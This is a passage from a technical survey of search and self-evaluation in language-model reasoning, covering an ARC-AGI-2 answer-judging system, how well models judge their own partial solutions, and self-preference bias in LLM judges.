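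The paper's diversity measurements don't explain that exception. The average distance between a model's answers and their centre was 0.35 for the Qwen base model, 0.40 for OLMo and 0.56 for Nemotron. Qwen's answers were the least varied and it lost the most, while OLMo's were more varied than Qwen's and it gained. Diversity may matter, but something else about these models must matter too.

Token limits are one possible explanation for the gains. The post-trained Nemotron model often ran out of tokens before it finished, and Choraria and colleagues attribute both its low baseline and its large gain to this. The two RLVR models also write long answers and have low baselines, so they may have had the same problem to a lesser extent. If so, part of the benefit came from giving the models another chance at questions they hadn't finished answering.

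The search also depended on an answer key, since refinement began only after an answer was found to be wrong. The scores therefore apply to users who have a reliable goal test. They don't show whether a reasoning model can tell which of its own answers need more work.

### Judging whole answers

*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes one of the highest-profile wrapper results of early 2026, from a system that doesn't search over partial solutions. The system was built for ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver gets two guesses to infer the rule that connects them and apply it to a new grid.

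The system generates up to 29 complete answers with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5, stopping early if the first answers agree. Some prompts present the grids as text, some present them as an image, and some call for a program that carries out the transformation. Three runs of GPT-5.2 then act as judges. Each receives all the answers and their reasoning in one long prompt and picks the best two. A judge can also propose a new grid that combines parts of several answers. Each judge's first choice gets two points and its second gets one, and the system uses the two grids with the most points as its guesses.

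ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested the system on puzzles that Land hadn't seen. These were the leading scores when it announced the result in February 2026:

| System | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Land's system | 72.9% | \$38.99 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, high setting | 54.2% | \$15.72 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with a refinement wrapper by Poetiq | 54.0% | \$30.57 |
| GPT-5.2, highest setting | 52.9% | \$1.90 |

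The lead of 18.7 points is large, but Land's system cost about 20 times as much as one run of GPT-5.2 at its highest setting. A fair test would give the same judges 20 answers from GPT-5.2 at that setting. The system's cost may also be inflated, because many calls to GPT-5.2 failed and had to be repeated. The system scored 76.1% at \$19.69 on a public set of puzzles that Land had used to tune it.

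Much of the improvement seems to come from the variety of the answers. On the public set of 167 test grids, the judges solved seven more than a majority vote over the same answers would have, a gain of about four percentage points for 13% of the total cost. On at least six grids, only the prompts with images produced a correct answer. Land also found that fixed reasoning templates and repeated refinement made the answers more alike and lowered the score. Choraria and colleagues did get gains from refinement, but their search had information about which answers had failed.

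The judging is mostly self-evaluation, since GPT-5.2 wrote up to 21 of the 29 answers it judged. Programs could be run on the example grids, but this check isn't a goal test, because a program can fit every example and still get the new grid wrong. Land found that three GPT-5.2 judges did better than a panel of different models. On one puzzle, the solver had to see coloured shapes as something like spaceships with particles at the back. All 29 answers were wrong, and letting the judges combine them didn't help.

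Land also notes that single models released after he submitted his system in December 2025 had already narrowed its lead at a fraction of the cost, and he expects this to continue as the underlying models improve.

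## How well a model judges its own partial solutions

Land's judges compared finished answers. In a tree search, the evaluator has to score work that isn't finished, usually work by the same model.

### Why judging might be easier than solving

Self-evaluation assumes that a model can recognise a good solution more easily than it can produce one. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) argues that this holds for deductive problems, because solving one requires finding a whole chain of inferences from the premises to the conclusion, while checking a solution only requires confirming that each inference is valid.

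The assumption is safest when a simple procedure can check the answer. In graph colouring, the solver colours the points of a network so that no two connected points match. Finding a colouring can take an enormous amount of trial and error, but checking one takes a single look at each connection. Checking the product of two matrices by hand, however, means doing most of the multiplication again.

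Factual questions fall somewhere in between. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. The models learned to confirm a fact before they could state it, and the gap usually closed with more training. But the size of such a gap depends on how plausible the wrong answers in the test are. A model's own wrong answers are mostly plausible, like "London" as the capital of France, which the paper notes is much harder to reject than "Banana".

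Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, doubt that the argument that checking a solution is easier than finding one applies to language models at all. The argument compares the best algorithms for solving and checking, and a model may use neither. If the model does something closer to retrieving similar text, the formal difficulty of solving or checking is a poor guide to how well it will do either.

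Some flaws are also as hard to detect as they are to avoid. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested people and models on chains of reasoning with contradictions, invented facts or missing steps. Both had the most trouble with missing steps, probably because nothing in the text points to them.

For a partial solution, "impossible" is the hardest verdict to justify, and it is also the one that leads a search to abandon a branch. An evaluator can show that 4 and 6 can make 24 by writing 4 × 6, but to show that 10, 13 and 36 can't, it has to rule out up to 108 sequences of operations. *Large Language Models in Numberland* (2025) reports that o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, sometimes decided wrongly that a game of 24 had no solution. It solved 73% of an easier set of games and 27% of a harder set. Newer models may well do better, but they still have no short proof of impossibility to rely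 on.

### Measuring an evaluator

Pair accuracy, the measure in Chen and colleagues' table of evaluators, is the chance that an evaluator scores a right answer above a wrong one. Researchers often report it as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Its value is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

If the evaluator gives a verdict instead of a score, its false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts, and its false rejection rate is the share of right answers it rejects. The share of accepted answers that are right depends on both rates and on how often the proposer is right. The formula is the same as for the step checker in the ten-step problem.

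*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the proposer's success rate from this share to get "verifier gain", an estimate of how much accuracy would improve if a program kept sampling until the evaluator accepted an answer. The good checker in the ten-step problem had error rates of 10%. When 30% of the proposed steps were right, 79% of the steps it accepted were right. If only 2% of the proposed steps were right, that figure would be 16%. False acceptances therefore do the most damage on hard problems, which are the ones people would want a search for.

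Calibration measures whether stated probabilities match actual frequencies. If a well-calibrated evaluator gives many answers a 0.8 probability of being right, about 80% of them should be right. Calibration helps in deciding whether to trust an answer, but it doesn't guarantee that the evaluator can choose between answers.

An evaluator can score well on standard measures and still not help a search choose between attempts at the same problem. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 attempts right on an easy problem and 10 of 100 right on a hard one. An evaluator recognises which problem is which, and gives every easy attempt 0.9 and every hard one 0.1. It is perfectly calibrated. If it accepts everything above 0.5, its verdicts are 90% accurate, both error rates are 10%, and its AUROC over all 200 attempts is 0.90. By these measures it matches the good checker in the earlier ten-step example. But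 because it gives all attempts at the same problem the same score, a search using it would do no better than choosing at random.

A search chooses between attempts at the same problem, so its evaluator needs to compare those attempts accurately. Many published scores pool attempts at different problems, and some of the evaluator's apparent accuracy may come from recognising which problems are hard.

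### Finished answers, wrong steps and future prospects

People use "verification" for at least three tasks: judging a finished answer, finding the first wrong step, and predicting whether a partial solution can still succeed, which is what tree search needs.

A step can be correct and still make the answer unreachable. In the Game of 24 with 4, 9, 10 and 13, the equation 4 × 9 = 36 is true, but the numbers it leaves can't make 24. A checker looking for errors would pass it, so Yao and colleagues prompted their evaluator to judge whether the remaining numbers could reach 24. A wrong step also doesn't always ruin a solution, because models trained to reason can write a false line and correct it a few lines later.

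Whether a partial solution can still succeed is too weak a test for free text, because a model can nearly always abandon what it has written and start again. A more useful measure is the partial solution's true value, defined earlier as the share of its continuations that end in a right answer. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) measured this for failed attempts by Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, at competition problems. It cut each attempt at ten points and sampled 16 continuations from each point. In the attempts it shows, the success rate was high at first, dropped sharply at some point, and stayed low. A search with a good evaluator could return to a point just before the drop.

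This success rate also depends on the proposer. A stronger model may correctly finish a partial solution that a weaker one can't, so the evaluator has to predict both whether the partial solution can lead to a correct answer and whether the proposer will reach it.

A model can be good at judging whether each step of a proof is correct but worse at finding the first error. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tested models on both tasks, using 200 proofs written by frontier models, with each step labelled correct or incorrect. GPT-5 did well at both. Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to GPT-5 at labelling steps but fell behind at finding the first error. Strong models found the first error more reliably when they had to label every step than when the prompt asked for the error directly. These tests don't measure how well a model judges whether an unfinished proof is worth continuing.

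### Early results

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues gave some of the first solid evidence that a model can judge its own answers. They sampled an answer from a model, put it into a new prompt with the options "True" and "False", and used the model's probability of "True" as the score. For the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, answers that scored above 0.5 were much more likely to be right than answers in general.

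But models judged their own answers less well than answers from elsewhere. Without worked examples in the prompt, their scores stayed close to 0.5 and were poorly calibrated. Models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when a smaller model had written them. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own samples may lie near the boundary of what it treats as valid. Adding other sampled answers to the prompt for comparison helped with short factual answers, but less with mathematics and code.

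They also trained a model to predict, from the question alone, how often it would answer correctly. Of their experiments, this is the closest to what a search needs, since a partial solution is a question with some of the work already written. The model learned to make these predictions, but the skill carried over only partly to new kinds of task. When they trained the predictor only on trivia, its AUROC was 0.86 on new trivia questions but 0.62 on the GSM8K word problems. Adding training on arithmetic, code and story completion raised the GSM8K score to 0.75.

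Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, prompted models to review their answers and try again. After two rounds, GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 95.5% to 89.0%. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 41.8% on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test, where it often replaced a right answer with a plausible wrong one.

Earlier studies had reported gains because they used the answer key to decide when to stop. With the key, GPT-3.5 rose to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA, but random guessing would have done almost as well. The questions have five options, so if each wrong first answer were followed by up to two random guesses among the other four, with the key used to stop at a right answer, accuracy would have reached about 88%.

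Self-correction involves both judging and rewriting, so these losses can't all be attributed to poor judgement. The wording of the review prompt also mattered. One round of review lowered Llama 2's GSM8K score from 62% to 58% with one prompt and to 43.5% with another.

Stechly and colleagues measured GPT-4's mistakes as a checker, then compared a self-critique loop of up to 15 rounds with plain resampling and with a reliable checker written in code. Mystery Blocksworld is Blocksworld with its familiar names disguised.

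| Task | One answer | Self-critique | 15 samples, reliable checker | Wrong answers GPT-4 accepted | Right answers GPT-4 rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 28% | 10.4% | 20.7% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 40% | 6.5% | 95.8% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 68% | 18.6% | 15.5% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 9% | 0.5% | 97.1% |

Graph colouring is a textbook example of a problem that is hard to solve but easy to check, yet GPT-4 rejected nearly every correct answer. Its overall accuracy as a checker was 72.4%, lower than the 76.4% it would have scored by rejecting everything.

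The Game of 24 row is more surprising, because the loop scored only 3%. If GPT-4 had misjudged its own attempts at the listed rates, about 29% of the answers it accepted would have been right, given that 5% of its attempts were right. Some shortfall is expected, since GPT-4 may never solve the hardest games and each round added more failed attempts to the prompt. But the gap is large enough to suggest that GPT-4's own wrong answers were harder to reject than those in the checking test.

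### Newer models judging their own answers

Lu and colleagues tested 37 open models with up to 72 billion parameters on nine sets of problems. The models judged finished answers from themselves, from other models in the same family, and from models in other families. The gains were smallest when models judged their own answers and largest when they judged answers from other families. Models that solved more problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from other models in their family.

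The two strongest model families, Qwen3 and DeepSeek's, gained almost nothing from judging their own solutions, probably because they had already checked their work while writing them. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 and 73% from DeepSeek's models, compared with 1–2% from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A wrong answer from Qwen3 has therefore often passed one check by the same model before the evaluator receives it.

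Gains were larger on mathematics and logic puzzles than on questions that depend on knowledge, as the premise predicts. But the gain measure pools different problems, so an evaluator can score higher by recognising which ones are easy. Lu and colleagues did check the measure against actual resampling, and the two agreed more closely as the number of attempts rose from three to ten.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, which were among the strongest models available at the end of 2025. Each model tried to fix 100 software problems, and another copy of the same model then estimated the chance that each fix worked.

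| Model | Fixes that worked | Average estimate | AUROC after seeing the fix | AUROC before any attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The last column comes from copies that had read the problem and the code but hadn't seen an attempted fix. They could only judge how hard the task was, yet they did at least as well as the copies that had seen the fix. With 100 tasks, the differences between the two columns could be chance, but there is no sign that reading the fix helped. The reviewers also couldn't run tests, which an ordinary coding agent usually can.

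Prompting the models to look for bugs lowered their estimates, bringing them closer to the truth. For GPT-5.2-Codex, estimates fell by about the same amount for good and bad fixes, so the prompt didn't help distinguish the two. For the other two models, estimates fell more for bad fixes, but those differences weren't statistically significant.

Training can improve language models' weak self-judgement. According to *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), training specifically on verification made even small models much more accurate at checking their own solutions.

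Only some of the early negative results therefore still apply. Huang and colleagues found that review makes answers worse, but they tested models from 2023. Training for reasoning has since made useful self-checks part of the first answer, though another round of review by the same model often adds little. GPT-4's error rates on graph colouring are probably a poor guide to current models too. But the newer evidence is consistent with Stechly and colleagues' broader result that a reliable outside checker helps far more than self-critique, and with Kadavath and colleagues' observation that a model's own mistakes are unusually hard for it to judge.

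### Mistakes that the proposer and evaluator share

An evaluator can be good at finding mistakes in general and still miss the ones the proposer makes. Suppose it accepts every wrong answer it would have given itself and 20% of other wrong answers. If it would have given 60% of the proposer's wrong answers, it accepts 68% of them overall. If 30% of the proposer's answers are right and the evaluator rejects 10% of those, only 36% of the answers it accepts are right. If it shared none of the proposer's mistakes, 66% would be right.

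*Verification Mirage* (2026) tested whether models favor their own wrong answers to questions about medical images. Each model judged wrong answers from six models, including itself, in a fresh prompt that didn't identify the source. Even after the analysis adjusted for how lenient each evaluator was and how convincing each answer was, models were more likely to accept wrong answers they had produced themselves. A preference for their own style could contribute to this, but the same mistaken belief could also lead a model to give a wrong answer and then accept it.

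Using a different model as the evaluator only partly solves the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one leaderboard, they did so about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random errors if each question had three wrong options. Models from the same developer shared more errors, as did more accurate models, so a stronger evaluator from another developer may still share many of the proposer's mistakes.

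The best recent test of a second reviewer gives weak evidence that it helps. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had reportedly written. Two reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4, another company's model, found 56.7%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did about as well as the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4's ability may have mattered more than its independence. The records of the same-model reviews also lack the original output. Planted errors may be easier for a model to catch than its own, and *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) reports that even training on planted errors didn't teach models to correct themselves.

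### Predicting success before the end

An evaluator can predict whether a partial solution will succeed only if the outcome is predictable at that point. *PS-PPO* (2026) cut solutions to MATH problems partway through and sampled 32 continuations from each cut. Among the solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B that ended correctly, 83% had a success rate of at least 80% when continued from the halfway point, and 93% did when continued from the three-quarter point. The outcome is therefore often predictable from a partial solution, though the figures overstate how much the first half determines it, because some of these problems were probably easy from the start.

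The model may have internal information about how its solution will turn out. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, and found a signal about the final outcome within the first few tokens of reasoning, even after balancing the problems by difficulty. A wrapper that asks the model for a verdict in words may not have access to that signal.

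Kaddour and colleagues also asked models to estimate their chance of success at 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through each coding attempt. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% to 17%, but it fell about as much for attempts that succeeded as for those that failed. Its AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.52. GPT-5.2-Codex's AUROC stayed close to 0.5, the level of random guessing, while Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 0.49 to 0.64.

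*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in longer research tasks. Five open models, from Qwen3.5-27B to the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.6, searched the web to answer difficult questions and gave a confidence score after every step. The final scores separated right answers from wrong ones well, with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, neither the scores nor four measures based on token probabilities exceeded an AUROC of 0.60, and combining them didn't help.

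Li and colleagues attribute much of this to changes of direction. On BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions, 87% of attempts changed direction at least once, and the average was 8.5 changes. A low score halfway through may apply to an approach that the model is about to drop. Confidence predicted the outcome better after the last change.

This might be less of a problem for a tree search, because the program can keep each approach in a separate branch and switch between them itself. That would help most with models that stay on the approach they are given. If a model changes course within a branch, the evaluator is still scoring a plan that the model may abandon at the next step. In Li and colleagues' experiments, restarting after a finished attempt with low confidence worked better than intervening partway through. Restarting in this way is closer to repeated sampling with a good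 final selector than to pruning a tree.

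## Self-preference in models that score their own output

A search can tolerate random mistakes from its evaluator because repeated checks average them out. Self-preference is harder to deal with because it always pushes the scores in the same direction.

An evaluator shows self-preference if it scores its own output above equally good output from elsewhere. Let $s_J(y)$ be the score that a judge $J$ gives to an answer $y$, let $y_J$ be the judge's own answer, and let $y_K$ be another model's. The bias is the average difference

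$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, s_J(y_J) - s_J(y_K) \;\middle|\; y_J \text{ and } y_K \text{ are equally good} \,\right].$$

The condition matters because a strong model should usually prefer its own work to a weak model's.

Other biases can look like self-preference. A judge that rewards length will favour its own answers if they are long, but it will favour anyone else's long answers just as much. A judge that makes the same error as the proposer will accept the resulting wrong answer whoever wrote it. The order of the answers can also affect the judge's choice. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), swapping the order of two summaries changed GPT-4's choice in 25% of pairs, GPT-3.5's in 58% and Llama 2's in 89%. Random choices would change half the time, so a rate well above 50% means that the judge is often choosing by position. Most studies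 therefore show the judge every pair in both orders.

### Separating preference from quality

Suppose model A judges 100 pairs of answers, each containing one of its own and one of model B's, and an outside check shows which answer is better. An unbiased judge picks the better answer 85% of the time and, when the two are equally good, picks each model's answer equally often.

| Better answer | Pairs | A picks its own | Unbiased judge picks A's |
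|---|---|---|---|
| A's | 60 | 54 | 51 |
| B's | 20 | 8 | 3 |
| Equally good | 20 | 12 | 10 |
| All pairs | 100 | 74 | 64 |

Model A picks its own answers 74 times out of 100, 24 more than an even split. But the unbiased judge also picks A's answers 64 times, so only ten of those 24 remain after controlling for quality.

Even the second row may overstate the bias. Suppose A also compares B's 20 better answers with answers from a third model that are as bad as A's own, and picks the bad answer seven times. Then A is poor at judging these questions, and its authorship explains only one of the eight times it picked its own answer.

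Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, show how far the raw figure can mislead. They collected 9,312 judgements from four families of open models on answers from the same families. No judge assessed its own output, so the study measured preference for a model's family. Qwen's judge gave its own family's answers 16 percentage points more support than it gave the others, while Yi's judge gave its own family's answers 0.4 points less. These raw figures partly reflect quality, because Qwen's answers were the strongest of the four and Yi's were the weakest. Compared with the support other judges gave the same answers, Qwen's and Yi's judges each favoured their own family by 7.6 points, Gemma's by 8.4 and Llama's by 3.4.

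### Recognition or familiarity

Panickssery and colleagues asked whether models favour their own text because they recognise it. They took 1,000 news articles and their human-written summaries from each of two datasets, then generated more summaries with GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B. They showed each model its own summary alongside another, without saying who wrote either. In one prompt they asked which summary was better, and in another they asked which one the model had written.

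All three models favoured their own summaries. The study had no human quality ratings for these comparisons, but comparing the models' scores is enough to detect bias in at least one of them. For example, if GPT-4 gives its own summaries an average preference of 0.7 over GPT-3.5's, and GPT-3.5 gives its own 0.6 over GPT-4's, the two scores total 1.3, whereas they would total 1 if the models agreed about quality.

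GPT-4 picked out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. After fine-tuning on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so with over 90% accuracy, and their self-preference rose roughly in line with their recognition. This doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference, because fine-tuning for recognition also made the models more confident in their choices generally, which could have raised both measures. Models fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, showed the same relationship between recognition and self-preference.

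In a separate test, Panickssery and colleagues put authorship labels on the summaries. When they swapped the labels on one of the two datasets, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to preferring the summary wrongly labelled as their own. On the other dataset, the swap made no clear difference. Labels can therefore influence a judge, but a search wrapper doesn't normally include them.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a simpler cause, that models favour text they can easily predict. They used human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two models. They measured bias as how often a judge agrees with people who preferred its answer, minus how often it agrees with people who preferred the other answer. GPT-4 agreed with 1,852 of the 1,960 votes for its own answers but only 118 of the 278 votes against them. This gives a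 bias of 0.52, the highest of the eight models. Three of the others had slightly negative scores.

That bias score of 0.52 isn't good evidence of self-preference, because human votes are noisy. Suppose GPT-4's answer was better in 95% of pairs, and people voted for the better answer 90% of the time. They would vote against GPT-4 in 14% of pairs, close to the 12% in the data. In about two thirds of those pairs, GPT-4's answer would be the better one. A judge that never made a mistake would then agree with 99% of the votes for GPT-4 and 32% of the votes against it, so its "bias" score would be 0.67.

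The evidence on familiarity doesn't depend on that measure. Wataoka and colleagues grouped pairs of answers by the difference in their perplexity. Four of the six models they could test favoured the more predictable, low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. Whether the judge had written the answer itself also made little difference for four of the six. The analysis left out GPT-4, which had the highest bias score, because its interface didn't provide the necessary probabilities. Newer Llama models showed the same tendency when they judged other models' answers.

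Awuni and colleagues found a similar pattern across model families. Judges gave tokens in their own family's answers about twice the probability they gave tokens in other families' answers. Adding this familiarity to a statistical model that already controlled for quality, style and length shrank the same-family effect by 61%. Familiarity may not have caused that share of the preference, since some other feature could make text both easier to predict and more highly rated. But together with Wataoka and colleagues' results, this finding makes familiarity a more convincing explanation than recognition for much of the effect.

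### How much of the preference is justified

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used questions with checkable answers in mathematics, factual knowledge and programming. Eleven judges with 3 to 72 billion parameters compared their own answers with those of seven other models. The analysis used pairs in which exactly one answer was right.

When Qwen2.5-72B picked its own answer to a MATH problem, it was right to do so 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other model's was right, it still picked its own 86% of the time. Both can be true because a model that has the right answer in 97 of 100 such pairs and always picks its own would be justified in 97% of its choices, but would choose wrongly every time its own answer was wrong. The first figure mostly reflects how well the model solves problems, while the second measures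 how it chooses when its own answer is wrong, which is when a search is most needed.

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested whether such failures depend on who wrote the answer. They reran four earlier studies with the control from the worked example, replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control.

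The remaining bias varied a lot. On MATH, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average preference of 54%, of which 20 points remained after the control. This result is based on only 20 wrong answers, which suggests that the 86% is also based on few cases. On the factual questions, 19 of its 62 points remained. In the rerun of Panickssery and colleagues' summary experiment, GPT-4 favoured other models' inferior summaries over its own by about 20 points. GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior, so its own preferences may have affected the result.

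For search, though, the control excludes errors that matter. A judge that accepts a wrong answer because it contains a familiar mistake will probably accept another model's version of that mistake too. Roytburg and colleagues count this as general evaluator error, which is correct if the question is whether a model favours itself, but a search loses the right branch whether or not the error comes from self-preference.

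### Newer models don't all favour themselves

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models, many of them from 2025, on everyday requests. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the answers on a ten-point scale, and the researchers treated two answers as equally good if their average ratings differed by at most 0.25. They then measured how often each judge picked its own answer in both presentation orders, and compared this with how often it picked a designated answer when other models had written both.

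| Judge | Picks its own answer | Baseline | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +22.6 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 37.3% | 33.7% | +3.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 |

Eight models favoured their own output, nine favoured other models' output, and three showed almost no bias. A designer therefore can't assume that a model will overrate its own work, or that a stronger model will judge more fairly.

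However, the baseline measures how consistently a judge chooses between other models' answers and doesn't correct for the style of the judge's own answers. If a model writes detailed answers and prefers detail in anyone's work, that whole preference counts as self-preference. Comparing several judges on the same answers, as Awuni and colleagues did, would help separate self-preference from a preference for a style. Some of the negative results are also weak evidence against self-preference. DeepSeek-R1 picked its own answer in both orders less than 1% of the time, but it also rarely made a consistent choice between other models' answers.

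### What might reduce the bias

Hiding the author's name is easy, but it removes only the effect of labels. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that such labels can bias judges in both directions. Familiar wording remains, so another approach is to paraphrase the answers or replace some words with synonyms. Roytburg and colleagues reran an earlier study of this method on reading-comprehension questions. Before their control, the three judges showed an average preference of 30% to 35% for their own wrong answers. After it, two showed no self-preference and the third showed 6.5 points. Paraphrasing may have had little self-preference to remove.

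Having models reason before giving a verdict has had mixed results in reducing self-preference. In Chen, Wei and colleagues' mathematics experiments, Qwen2.5-7B chose its own wrong answer over a right one 57% of the time without reasoning first and 19% with it. Roytburg and colleagues found less consistent benefits after adding their control, and in some cases Qwen models favoured their own output more after reasoning.

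Yang and colleagues had judges compare relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity separately, then take a majority vote. They report that this reduced bias by 31.5% on average. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) instead tries changing the style of the responses and the data used to train the judge.

The most direct remedy is to use an evaluator from another model family. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) recommends reserving one family for evaluation, but warns that overlapping training data may preserve some of the bias. A mixed panel of judges also needs to be balanced. In Awuni and colleagues' study, 18.5% of comparisons came out differently when one judge shared a family with one of the candidates than when the panel was balanced.

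### What familiarity does inside a tree

When a model scores steps in a tree that it proposed itself, a preference for its own work doesn't change their ranking if it adds the same bonus $b$ to every score. A step of quality $q_i$ then scores $q_i + b$, and $b$ cancels when two steps are compared. The bonus can still matter if the program uses a fixed threshold, as the depth-first version of Tree of Thoughts does, because it lets more bad steps through. It can also matter in a mixed pool such as Land's, where GPT-5.2 judged its own answers alongside those of other models.

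Familiarity doesn't cancel, because a model finds some of its own steps much easier to predict than others. Let $p_i$ be the probability of step $i$, and suppose the evaluator's score is

$$s_i = q_i + w \log p_i,$$

where $w$ is the weight it gives to familiarity beyond what familiarity shows about quality. Suppose a good but unusual step has quality 0.8 and probability 0.05, while a common mistake has quality 0.5 and probability 0.6. The mistake is 12 times as likely, and the natural logarithm of 12 is about 2.5, so the evaluator ranks the mistake higher whenever $w$ is above 0.12. Search is supposed to rescue unlikely steps like the good one here, so the bias does most damage where search has most to offer.

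Even a small bias could greatly increase the number of proposals a search needs to find a long solution. In the ten-step problem, the good checker accepted 90% of right steps and 10% of wrong ones, and the search needed about 295 proposals. If the right steps are less familiar than the wrong ones, and this shifts the acceptance rates by seven points, to 83% and 17%, the search needs about 1,350 proposals. Awuni and colleagues measured an average same-family effect close to seven points, but they measured preferences between chat answers, and the effect may not be the same size for reasoning steps.

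Some search methods, such as self-evaluation guided beam search, would count familiarity twice because their scores already include a step's probability. In the earlier example, the less likely but better line still led by 0.40 to 0.32. If familiarity also multiplied each correctness score by the square root of the line's probability, both lines would score about 0.27, nearly eliminating the better line's lead.

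Familiarity is often a useful guide, though. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, ranking by step probability alone worked better than ranking by self-evaluation alone, and Levin Tree Search uses only step probability. Likely steps tend to be right on problems that the model usually solves. The argument therefore applies mainly to problems where the model's most likely step is wrong, and penalising every familiar step would harm results on other problems.

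This effect in tree search is inferred from studies of finished answers. A direct test would give the evaluator the same correct step in two equally clear wordings, one to which the model assigns high probability and one to which it assigns low probability. If the more probable wording consistently scored higher, familiarity would be affecting the search. Awuni and colleagues call for a similar experiment on finished answers that varies how predictable the text is while keeping its quality fixed.

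### When refinement raises the score but not the quality

In a self-refinement loop, a model writes a draft, criticises it and rewrites it, often keeping the version it scores highest. If the score rewards familiarity as well as quality, the loop increases both, and the model's own scores can't show how much of the gain is in quality.

Suppose quality and the familiarity bonus vary independently and normally between drafts, and the bonus has twice the standard deviation of quality. If the model writes eight drafts and keeps the highest-scoring one, the score rises on average by 3.2 times the standard deviation of quality, but quality rises by only 0.6. Scoring on quality alone would have raised quality by 1.4. If later drafts stop getting better but still differ in wording, all further gains in score come from familiarity. Keeping the last draft in the prompt may make the problem worse, because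 it makes similar text easier for the model to predict.

Xu and colleagues (2024) report in *Pride and Prejudice* that self-refinement amplifies a model's bias towards its own output. Wataoka and colleagues note that studies of this kind often cover only tasks such as translation and summarisation, and judge quality by automatic comparison with reference texts. Such comparisons can give a low score to a good answer that is worded unusually.

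Tree of Thoughts has a milder form of the problem in its writing task, where GPT-4 both voted on the passages and graded the results. The chain-of-thought passages weren't selected by those votes, so any bias in GPT-4's scoring that influenced the votes could also raise the tree search's grade, even if readers didn't share it.

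## Prompted evaluators and trained process reward models

A model's preference for familiar text affects which solutions a search returns, even though nobody wrote that preference into a prompt. The evaluator's instructions are therefore only part of a wrapper's objective (whatever its choices favour in practice). Many wrappers also use a process reward model (PRM) as the evaluator, and a typical PRM has no written instructions.

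### Four places for an objective

A search's objective can come from the evaluator's prompt, the evaluator's weights, the steps the proposer tends to generate, or the code that combines the scores and stops the search. In Game of 24, the prompt gives the evaluator the target number, and the evaluator's weights determine how readily it accepts a line that looks familiar. The search can only choose among steps the proposer generates. The code assigns 20 points to "sure" and 1 to "likely", which determines how much one overly high rating affects the combined score.

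We can test how much each place matters by changing it, holding the other three fixed, and checking whether the chosen solutions change. Two of Yao and colleagues' experiments come close to this test. In Game of 24, replacing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 as the proposer, with the same evaluator and code, lowered the success rate by 43 percentage points. In the crosswords, the code returned the deepest grid. Returning the best grid would have solved seven puzzles instead of four, with no change to either model.

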